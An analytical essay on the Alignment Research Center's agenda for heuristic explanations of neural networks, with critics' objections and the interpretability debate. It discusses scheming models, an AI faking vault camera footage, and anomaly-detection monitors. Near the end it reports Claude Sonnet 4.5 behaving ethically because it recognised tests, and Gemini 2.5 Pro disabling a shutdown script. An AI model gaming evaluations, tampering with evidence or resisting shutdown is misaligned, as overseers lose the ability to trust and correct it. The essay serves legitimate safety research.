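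Studying a frontier model couldn't settle whether the conjecture is true. The conjecture covers all reversible circuits, and if nobody can explain something a large model does, the explanation may be hard to find. Small circuits are more useful because researchers can examine huge numbers of them. Vaintrob reports, with some uncertainty, that Matolcsi tested some cases this way and found that simple surprising properties tended to have explanations.

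### What random networks do by chance

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a step from circuits towards neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. Whether a network's behaviour is a coincidence depends on what random networks usually do, so they looked for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, like those of random reversible circuits.

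Random ReLU networks don't have this property. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the next layer receives somewhat similar values for any two inputs. By Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, two inputs with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. A very deep network of this kind gives similar outputs for every input, so it wouldn't be surprising if all its outputs had some property in common.

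Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that the correlations die away with depth exactly when the non-linear function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin, meets this condition. ReLU meets it too if one subtracts 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from its output.

They then propose a version of ARC's conjecture for random tanh networks with *n* inputs and *n* outputs, and take no position on whether it is true. In their version, the coincidence is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output in which all *n* numbers are negative. This seems to need a small repair. If the outputs are independent, each input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so we would expect about one such input, and about 37% of random networks would have none, which is too common to be an outrageous coincidence. Requiring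 only the first half of the numbers to be negative would make the coincidence rare enough.

The result also needs very wide networks. The dependence between outputs shrinks much more slowly than in reversible circuits, and Dunbar and Aaronson say that matching the circuits might take a width that grows exponentially. Their result gives ARC a better baseline for judging what counts as surprising in a network, but it covers only networks with random weights, so it doesn't test whether surprising behaviour in a trained network has an explanation.

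### What it costs to find one

An explanation is of little use to a developer if finding it takes a thousand times as long as training the model. Christiano considers finding explanations quickly enough the riskier of his two bets. ARC wants to look for explanations during training because the weights might be scrambled.

Matolcsi's main objection is about how the search would select what to explain. When he was at ARC, the plan was to define a score for explanations and run an automatic search for a good one alongside training, using a limited amount of computation. He gives the example of a model that had learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but had learned no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But if the score rewarded that explanation, the search might use all its computation rediscovering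 Newton's physics, which the model never learned, and never reach the parts of the model where deception could be hidden.

In the discussion that followed, a defender of the plan pointed out that training faces a similar problem. Gradient descent finds a workable balance between memorising facts and deriving them from something more general just by lowering one score, without anyone specifying which facts to memorise. A score for explanations might do the same. The reply was that gradient descent uses a model's capacity for whatever improves its predictions, whereas ARC's search would have to explain scheming even where it makes no difference to the model's performance.

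By 2026 ARC believed it no longer needed to divide up the search. In its new plan, the explanation records all the structure that training put into the model. The estimator handles everything else by calculating for longer, as it does for random networks, so the accidental details of the weights need no explanation. Presumably the search could also ignore gravity in Matolcsi's example, since the model contains two separate facts and no theory. ARC admits this makes the plan look more ambitious. ARC no longer has to decide what matters, but the explanation now has to be complete, and ARC hasn't managed that for its 432-parameter network.

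Matolcsi also argues that a language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next piece of text, so the search would have to find an explanation of that skill general enough to cover whatever the developer trained the model to do later. Matolcsi adds that the developer might build on a model whose basic training finished years earlier, before ARC could observe it. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC thought this could be fatal to its plan, and might have to ask the developer to train a new model from scratch.

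He gives the ambitious version of the agenda about a 0% chance of working, and says his former colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%. Hilton replied that several of these objections amount to the claim that the plan is incredibly ambitious, and that he basically agrees. He would already value a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, even if ARC had to revise its plans for using it.

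Researchers can't yet test the claim about running time, because ARC doesn't have a general explaining algorithm. If it had one, they could run it on networks of several sizes and compare its running time with the time taken to train them. If the ratio kept rising with size, that would be strong evidence against ARC's claim. Large models would be important for this test, because a ratio that held steady up to a million weights might not stay steady up to a trillion.

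### Facts that come from the data

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "Barack" with "Obama". Someone who studied its weights might learn how it produces the name, but not why a man with that name became president. Matolcsi calls such facts *empirical regularities* and thinks they are the most likely reason for ARC's project to fail.

An explanation has to take some of these facts as given. But if it could take any pattern as given, it could assume that the model behaves well whenever people test it. ARC needs that pattern explained, because a deceptive model would also behave well in tests.

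The tasks in AlgZoo avoid this difficulty because they are purely mathematical. Matolcsi accepted them as a warm-up but feared they would sidestep the problems that worried him most. Hilton first hoped that a framework for neural networks could be useful without a solution to this problem. After more thought, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment could avoid it, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. He still wanted to develop heuristic explanations first because he expected them to make the problem more concrete.

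In his overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer suggests that only the analysis of the model has to be mechanistic, and that the data can be studied through samples. For example, how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice can't be deduced and has to be learned by counting. Winer thinks sampling the data is safe because gradient descent has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nothing has shaped the world for that purpose. The exception is data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples.

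In Winer's simplest example, the network takes a single number as input, drawn from a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. A sampler would run the network on *T* such numbers and average the outputs. Winer would use the same numbers to estimate the mean, then calculate the network's average output for a normal distribution with that mean. Both methods have a squared error proportional to 1/*T*, but Winer's has a smaller constant.

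As an invented example, suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network outputs 1 when its input is greater than 3 and 0 otherwise. The network's true average output is 0.135%. With 100 samples, there is an 87% chance that no input exceeds 3, in which case the sampler's estimate is zero. The same 100 inputs typically give the mean to within about 0.1. An estimated mean that is 0.1 too low gives a calculated average of 0.10%, and one that is 0.1 too high gives 0.19%.

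The improvement depends on knowing that the distribution is normal. If extreme inputs are more common than in a normal distribution, the calculated average could be far too low, and it would be hard to detect the error from 100 ordinary inputs. Winer accepts that the method probably needs some prior assumption about the data, which for images or text might be that they come from a generative model of a certain size. ARC has spent very little time on these problems, though Winer thinks they have become well-defined technical questions.

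In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi gives an example in which the data could matter for safety. A model behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each of these properties appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. As with Neyman's three one-in-a-million conditions, the probability of all three depends on whether they are independent. It is 8 × 10⁻¹² if they are and 2 × 10⁻⁴ if they always occur together. Here, though, any connection between them is a fact about the prompts people write, so studying the model's structure may not reveal it.

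ARC again answers that the explanation should use the information in the model, so if the weights reflect a connection between unkind and untrue prompts, the explanation should include it. Matolcsi thinks this is reasonable but doubts it would help developers predict ordinary misbehaviour, because in most cases the model won't contain information about how often something will trigger it.

In 2026 ARC also said more definitely that an explanation should take as given the simplest facts from which the model's behaviour follows. One simple fact is that "Obama" follows "Barack", which a model can represent with a tiny share of its weights. The fact that a particular model always behaves well when asked to is about as complicated as the model itself, so the explanation should derive it from simpler facts and the model's calculations. ARC now wants to explain those calculations completely. In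 2025 it was prepared to take as given that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, but it now wants to calculate how much losing a queen would reduce a particular network's chance of beating a particular opponent.

The same approach is supposed to cover the tools a model uses. For example, ARC would learn from data that a calculator gives correct answers, and take that as given when explaining why a model that uses one does well. Matolcsi thinks this is risky when the tools are people or other AI systems. If the explanation is that an AI hired competent people to protect a diamond and they did what it asked, a reader can't tell whether they guarded the diamond or faked the camera footage.

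ARC's preference for simple facts seems sensible, but nobody has tested it. ARC plans to test it once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. AlphaZero would be an example, because it had no training set. Explaining a network like AlphaZero would show that ARC's methods work on large trained networks before ARC has to deal with real data.

Experiments on real language models are more relevant to this problem than to whether explanations exist, but they don't need a frontier model, because GPT-2 already contains plenty of facts like the one about Obama. Researchers could test whether simple facts about text, together with a small language model's weights, account for how well the model predicts. Even this test needs an estimator that works on trained networks, which ARC doesn't have. If such an estimator existed, researchers could use larger models to find out whether the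 list of facts stays manageable.

### Directing the effort at catastrophes

Most of the structure in a large model has nothing to do with catastrophes. While Matolcsi was at ARC, its theorists hoped to narrow the search with a catastrophe detector, the slow but trusted AI system that would examine a stronger model's actions. They would attach the detector to the model, treat the two as one network, and explain why that network almost never flags a catastrophe. The search could then focus on the parts of the model that affect the detector's output.

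In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi doubts that a detector would help in this way. He compares a strong chess network with an algorithm that chooses its moves by searching every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search. A fast model and a detector that reasons through long chains of text may have just as little in common. The detector would then define what counts as a catastrophe but wouldn't help anyone find its cause inside the model.

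He has a related worry about flagging actions that a model takes for unusual reasons. A scheming model cooperates during training because cooperating helps it gain power, and later attacks for the same reason. A broad definition of "the usual reason" would therefore cover the attack, but a narrow one might, for example, raise an alarm whenever a thief used an unfamiliar drill.

ARC's proposed solution assumes that tampering is fragile. Suppose an AI fakes the footage from two cameras, and researchers work out what would have happened if it had taken only half of its actions. One camera might show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If an honest AI took only half of its actions, a thief might get the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi points out that the cameras can also disagree when the AI is honest. If the thief is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them,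 taking away half of the AI's actions leaves one camera undefended. He says that ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

In his reply to Matolcsi, Hilton called three of the objections the most serious: false alarms, probabilities too small to train against, and facts from the data. He added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them all. ARC's newer plan makes the first part of the task easier, because the explanation covers the whole model and nobody has to direct it at catastrophes in advance. But a very specific question may need extra advice about as long as the question itself. It isn't clear how ARC would supply that advice for a trigger nobody can write down, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048.

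Researchers could already run some relevant experiments on large current models. They could remove parts of a model's plans, or add noise to its activations, and see whether signs of tampering appear. Matolcsi calls this a very promising direction. These experiments don't require an explanation of the model, so success would support the idea that tampering is fragile but wouldn't show that heuristic explanations work.

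### Vaintrob's objection to the foundation

Vaintrob criticized the structure of the whole plan in a reply to Hilton's 2024 survey. Hilton's diagram showed heuristic explanations as the basis for low-probability estimation and anomaly detection, which in turn supported ARC's solutions to alignment. Vaintrob thought heuristic explanations were worth studying but saw no strong evidence that they should be the basis for the rest of the plan. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to build a theory of all physics on cellular automata (simple programs that update a grid of cells by fixed rules). Wolfram could draw a similar diagram, but cellular automata can be interesting without physics being based on them.

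Vaintrob wanted a less ambitious programme that tested its assumptions on actual networks. He gave the example of an image generator producing the random-looking texture of a cat's fur. He asked which parts of the network could be treated as independent when explaining how it does this, and said that ARC's theory did not yet suggest an answer.

Vaintrob also questioned ARC's worst-case reasoning. ARC avoids relying on assumptions about how networks behave, because training might produce a network that violates them. He replied that some of the most useful assumptions in physics hold unless the system changes in a large and noticeable way. If similar assumptions hold for neural networks, a theory that used them could be much more powerful than one that has to cover every possible network.

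Hilton called this probably the best critique he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and didn't claim to have fully answered it. He distinguished four things that ARC might require of an explanation.

| Requirement | Hilton's view |
|---|---|
| It is mathematical, not a story in words | Comfortable defending this |
| It fits ARC's ideas about information, such as surprise accounting | Quite promising |
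| It is loosely based on independence assumptions | A reasonable best guess, but ARC shouldn't be wedded to it |
| It meets more specific formal conditions | Probably too narrow, and ARC had focused on it too much |

He argues for mathematical explanations mainly because an AI system may have concepts that people have no words for. He also rejects the idea that something as complicated as a neural network can only be understood piece by piece. Like Christiano, he hopes that a procedure as simple as gradient descent can find the explanations. He considers experimental approaches more promising overall, but thinks they could all fail for the same reasons, and they already receive far more effort.

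Vaintrob partly changed his mind after Neyman published the no-coincidence conjecture and Scott Aaronson explained some of the ideas to him. He had thought ARC was wrong to look for one theory that combined logic with statistics. In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, he says the no-coincidence principle was the link he had missed. Suppose a circuit never outputs 00000. The reason may be logical, if the circuit's last step always sets the final bit to 1. It may also be partly statistical. If the final bit is a random function of only three input bits, which have eight possible settings, it will always be 1 with probability 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256. This is far less surprising than the same result from a random function of all the inputs. Explaining all such circuits would require both types of reason.

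Vaintrob became more optimistic about ARC, but he still thought its results weren't exciting enough to show that heuristic explanations would be very productive. He recommended more experiments on particular systems and less work on universal questions of logic and cryptography.

In his reply, Hilton said that ARC should look for concrete cases that would soon either make it give up its intuitions or make them more convincing to others. The random networks and AlgZoo are such cases, but so far they have done neither, since ARC beats sampling on shallow random networks but can't match it on a trained network with 432 parameters. Vaintrob's question about fur would be a harder test, because an image generator learns from real data. Researchers could try it on a generator much smaller than a frontier model. If an independence assumption beat sampling there, it would answer Vaintrob's objection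 better than further success with random weights.

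## What critics say is lost by staying away from current systems

Vaintrob and Matolcsi mostly question whether ARC's methods can work at all. Other researchers have more practical worries about doing safety research so far removed from current models. They have rarely named ARC when raising these worries, most of which come from a dispute that began in late 2025 among researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

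### Working for years on the wrong problem

Neel Nanda helped found that field and leads a team working on it at Google DeepMind. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Around the beginning of December, the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would now work on problems it could test on today's models.

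The team's main evidence is its own experience with *sparse autoencoders*. These break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature will mean something to people. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how closely the features could reproduce the original activations. Some designs improved this score, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful.

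The team learned far more by trying sparse autoencoders on particular tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few of the autoencoders' features would handle unfamiliar inputs better, but this was mostly wrong. The features were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. The team still concluded that sparse autoencoders didn't justify the effort the field was putting into them.

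Google DeepMind recommends *proxy tasks*, which stand in for a goal researchers can't test yet and give them an objective result. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal. The team doesn't count toy models, or language models as small as GPT-2 Small, among the most useful settings for this, because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It would still support a project on such models given a convincing case.

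This advice is for interpretability researchers in general, but Vaintrob had similarly asked ARC to test its assumptions on actual networks.

ARC replies that it has had concrete targets since 2025, which partly answers the objection. Sparse autoencoders had no set standard for success, whereas ARC's estimates must be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC has failed this test on deep random networks and on the 432-parameter network from AlgZoo.

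However, these tests measure only whether the estimates are accurate, and don't show whether they would help anyone prevent a catastrophe. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with ARC, calls methods for trained networks the contest's "ultimate goal" and says finding them is remarkably hard. Success on random networks is only weak evidence of progress toward that goal. ARC also gave up feedback from the kind of model it eventually hopes to explain when it moved to simpler networks after its 2024 experiment on language models.

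### The case for complete understanding, and ARC's place in it

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted a few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. A member of OpenAI's interpretability team wrote it in a personal capacity. It compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which shows a programmer at once which assumptions were mistaken, so they don't have to guess what is going wrong from a few printed values.

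The post also claims that this kind of research gets good feedback. For example, researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to start with weaker measures and make them stricter as the techniques improve.

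Explanations have become simpler, which is one sign of progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. By late 2025, they could explain behaviours about as complex with roughly half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because for the newer work they trained special models that are easier to interpret. These methods can't scale to frontier models, but according to the post, a fully interpretable GPT-1 should teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

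A commenter objected that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind. The commenter had also lost confidence that heuristic arguments could give robust answers without complete proof, because of effects such as *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one of them. The first objection does not apply to ARC's explanations, because nobody has to read them. Self-repair may still be a problem. If an estimator treats two parts as independent when one compensates for the other, its estimate will be wrong until it receives advice about the connection.

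ARC joined the debate in January 2026 when it released AlgZoo. It described its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". The approach is ambitious because ARC's worst-case reasoning requires using all the structure in a model. But ARC cares more about applications such as low-probability estimation than about understanding for its own sake, and it thinks partial success could bring practical benefits. So far it has shown such benefits only on random networks.

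Judging research by a score also has dangers. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly admit they are about to lie. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) goes further and claims that when interpretability research has to beat simpler methods on a metric, improving the metric takes the place of understanding.

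ARC's contest has run into a version of this problem, since variations of sampling did best at 32 layers. Besides the prizes for high scores, ARC offers $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves its understanding. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimised by a language model. ARC awards these prizes at its discretion, so even with a numerical target it depends on its researchers' judgement about what counts as progress.

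Chess could provide a more convincing test without a frontier model. Stockfish, a chess program, uses a small neural network to evaluate positions. When a reader asked about it, Christiano suggested starting without the network. ARC would take a position, assume that both players move at random, and estimate White's chance of winning more accurately than sampling could. He thinks this step is probably very tractable. ARC would then try to explain why the network's evaluations correlate with the results of such games. If it could also explain the network, he would consider that perhaps halfway to explaining a large language model. Explaining the network would meet Google DeepMind's standard for a good proxy task much better than another result on random networks.

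### Findings that needed a frontier model

Google DeepMind also argues that current models are much more interesting to study than earlier ones because they show hints of scheming, exploit flaws in their scoring, and detect when they are being tested. Researchers who avoid these models might miss something important. This argument also concerns the whole field, not ARC specifically.

The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model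 was running, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

An outside tester couldn't have done this, because it required changing the model's activations. The result is also hard to interpret. The model's true rate of misaligned behaviour could be higher than 8%, because the intervention only partly solved the problem. It could also be lower, because changing the activations may have had side effects. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this type of work.

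ARC had already designed its methods for models that behave well only when they think they are in training or being tested. Sonnet 4.5 makes that assumption more credible, but ARC didn't need this finding to justify its agenda. The finding would have been more useful for mechanistic anomaly detection, because a model that acts ethically after recognising a test is a natural example for trying out a definition of a "normal reason".

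The finding is also a challenge to ARC. Anthropic wanted to know how the model would behave if it were less sure that it was being tested, which is close to what ARC hopes to calculate from a model's weights. Lindsey's team got a rough answer without understanding much about how the model worked. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that this simple technique did better than more complex ones. It isn't guaranteed to work on a model that represents its awareness in a way researchers can't find, which is the case ARC is preparing for. But a developer that needs an answer before next month's release will use the technique that is already available.

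Some discoveries require access to a frontier model but not to its internals. Researchers at Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when they explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. In their tests, they gave the model a series of math problems and warned it that it would shut down before it finished them. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

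The team had considered studying the model's internals, but this would have been expensive, and the simpler method was enough. ARC's theorists could do this kind of research with ordinary access to a model that shows its reasoning, and could use smaller models for some of the work that requires access to internals. Researchers have already trained evaluation awareness into models with public weights, so ARC could study examples without a developer's help.

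One defence of staying away from current models is that the results won't depend on any one company's product. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues similarly for complete understanding, on the grounds that future AI will probably look very different from today's and researchers should look for knowledge that applies to both. Google DeepMind's team, however, expects the first truly dangerous systems to look fairly similar to current language models. Christiano seems closer to the team's view, since he suspects that AI will change less between now and broadly superhuman systems than it did in the last ten years. If he is right, researchers can learn a lot about future models from today's, which weakens this defence of ARC.

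Independence also makes ARC's results easier to check, which is a practical benefit whatever future AI looks like. Anyone can download the AlgZoo networks or generate random ones without a company's permission. An outsider can repeat the experiment on Sonnet 4.5's activations only if Anthropic provides access to them. This is a good reason to do some research on public models, but ARC could get the same benefit from public models much larger than those in AlgZoo.

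### ARC's pace and the pace of AI

Google DeepMind wants its research to be useful within about ten years. It particularly values results in the next two to five years, because it thinks advanced AI could come that soon. By this standard, ARC's agenda is a risky use of time.

Christiano's view of the risk strengthens this objection. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He worries that AI systems will take over AI research, and that each improvement will then produce more and better automated researchers. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano was very uncertain and thought it could take from several months to several years.

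By then, ARC had spent almost five and a half years moving from informal stories about a diamond in a vault to estimates that beat sampling on shallow random networks. Most of the measurable progress was recent. Neyman wrote in a post for ARC that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. If OpenAI's prediction is right, the time ARC has left is little more than a quarter of the time it has already used.

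Network size gives a rough idea of how far ARC has to go. ARC can more or less explain a network with 32 parameters, and it would have to double that size about 35 times to reach a trillion. Even at one doubling a month, this would take almost three years.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because ARC wants to find a general algorithm that could handle larger networks by using more computation, rather than analyse ever larger networks by hand. If ARC found one that worked on a network with 432 parameters, it might soon be able to apply it to networks with millions. The schedule therefore depends on when ARC finds the algorithm, and past progress is a poor guide to that. Even then, ARC would still have to deal with facts learned from real data, a problem it has put off.

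Christiano thinks that delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very hard and is less likely than not. He argues that people will be too busy to develop an alternative during an emergency. This is a reason for ARC to start now, but it doesn't show that ARC will finish, and Christiano thinks it probably won't.

His deadline of 6 to 12 months better answers the worry about wasted years. If ARC finds out by then that its approach has failed, the researchers can move to something else. But this only works if ARC treats continued failure as a reason to stop, even though such failures can't refute the matching sampling principle. ARC could make the deadline more meaningful by stating in advance which results would make it give up. Failing to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network would be an obvious candidate, since ARC has already described what would count as success.

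### Persuading a developer to use it

ARC doesn't expect its method to work on a finished model. Matolcsi worries about having to train a new one from scratch, which could also discourage developers from adopting the method. Google DeepMind has a related concern about models designed to be interpretable from the start. It sees some progress on them, but no signs that they will become cheap enough for frontier models.

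Even if ARC's method scaled as well as training does, a company might refuse to pay for the extra computation if its competitors weren't paying for it. Christiano worries that developers will implement existing alignment methods badly, so he would have to explain why the same companies would take more care with one that is more expensive and harder to understand.

AI companies might adopt ARC's methods if their usual tests stopped working, as the experience with Sonnet 4.5 suggests. Anthropic could learn very little from a score of 0% once the model could recognise the tests, so it turned to its interpretability researchers for help. Their technique needed few resources and worked on a finished model, so it is an encouraging precedent for research on internals but not for a method that has to run throughout training.

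Christiano's position at OpenAI may help ARC get a hearing there. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He could presumably tell people at OpenAI what ARC would need from a training run, but the announcement doesn't commit the company to providing it.

The appointment also complicates ARC's independence, because its executive director now helps oversee a company that might one day use its method. Christiano says that joining the board neither endorses nor criticizes OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all developers by results that outsiders can verify. It would be sensible to apply that standard to any future claim that ARC's method had made an OpenAI model safe.

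ARC doesn't need a developer's cooperation yet, since it can still test its methods on networks it trains itself, so the problem of adoption is no reason to stop the research now. But it does make success less valuable, because ARC could solve the mathematical problem and still find that nobody is willing to use the solution. ARC hasn't fully answered this objection, and it may not be able to until it has a working method and knows what using it would require.

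### What the same people could do elsewhere

The Google DeepMind team thinks one more interpretability researcher would probably do more good by working on safety problems in modern models than on complete reverse-engineering. It also expects researchers to put too much effort into basic science because they enjoy it. The team agrees that some researchers should still follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many.

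Readers of ARC's announcement were also divided. One argued that people can almost never predict how a great scientific discovery will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The first argument applies only loosely to ARC, which has explained in detail how its theory would be useful but has more trouble making the theory work.

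Wiblin reports that hundreds of people work on mechanistic interpretability, compared with ARC's five full-time researchers. If all five switched to studying current models, the number of people doing so would hardly rise. The loss is larger for particular individuals. Christiano acknowledges that he is passing up many other options to lead ARC, though he still spends one day a week at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

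ARC can also reply that its problems suit mathematicians and physicists who might not otherwise work on AI safety. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes the visit of a physicist who had stopped following technical safety research closely after 2022. ARC supplied small projects suited to a background in statistical physics, and the physicist had a lot of fun with them and hoped to continue. Winer, who invited the physicist, was himself a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

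ARC usually hires people after a ten-week research visit and is especially interested in computer scientists, mathematicians and theoretical physicists. Its contest lets people contribute without joining.

This reply does weaken the concern that ARC draws researchers away from current models, because a physicist who would otherwise have stayed in physics would not have worked on them. It works less well for people who already have experience with large models. It also doesn't show that ARC's problems are the right ones for these mathematicians to work on, since a badly chosen problem can be just as enjoyable to solve.

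### A backup that fails for different reasons

Christiano's main argument for putting people and time into ARC is that its success doesn't depend on the same assumptions as most other alignment research. The mainstream methods for influencing how models generalise could all fail together if capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers set up the training. Christiano told a reader that ARC's methods would probably still work then, because they would let a developer penalise a model for what it would do outside training.

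If this worked, it would answer the objection about opportunity cost. One more researcher on a mainstream method adds little protection against a problem that defeats all of those methods, so a project that might survive the problem can be worth funding even if it is less likely to succeed.

But Christiano also described two ways in which ARC's plan is less independent than this suggests. The plan still needs machine learning to model the real world, and ARC's analysis of an AI system's behaviour would assume that its models of the data generalise well. ARC also needs a way to refer to things it can't define mathematically, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. Christiano has some ideas for this, but says they are "far from a complete story".

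ARC's plan would also fail, along with ambitious interpretability, if networks had no explanation that anyone could find in a reasonable time. Christiano considers the two approaches quite similar, and names ambitious interpretability as the largest exception to his description of current alignment research. He thinks ARC's version is significantly more likely to succeed, but that judgement depends on the same two bets about explanations as the rest of the plan. A developer can't use ARC's work as a backup until at least some of its methods work on trained networks.
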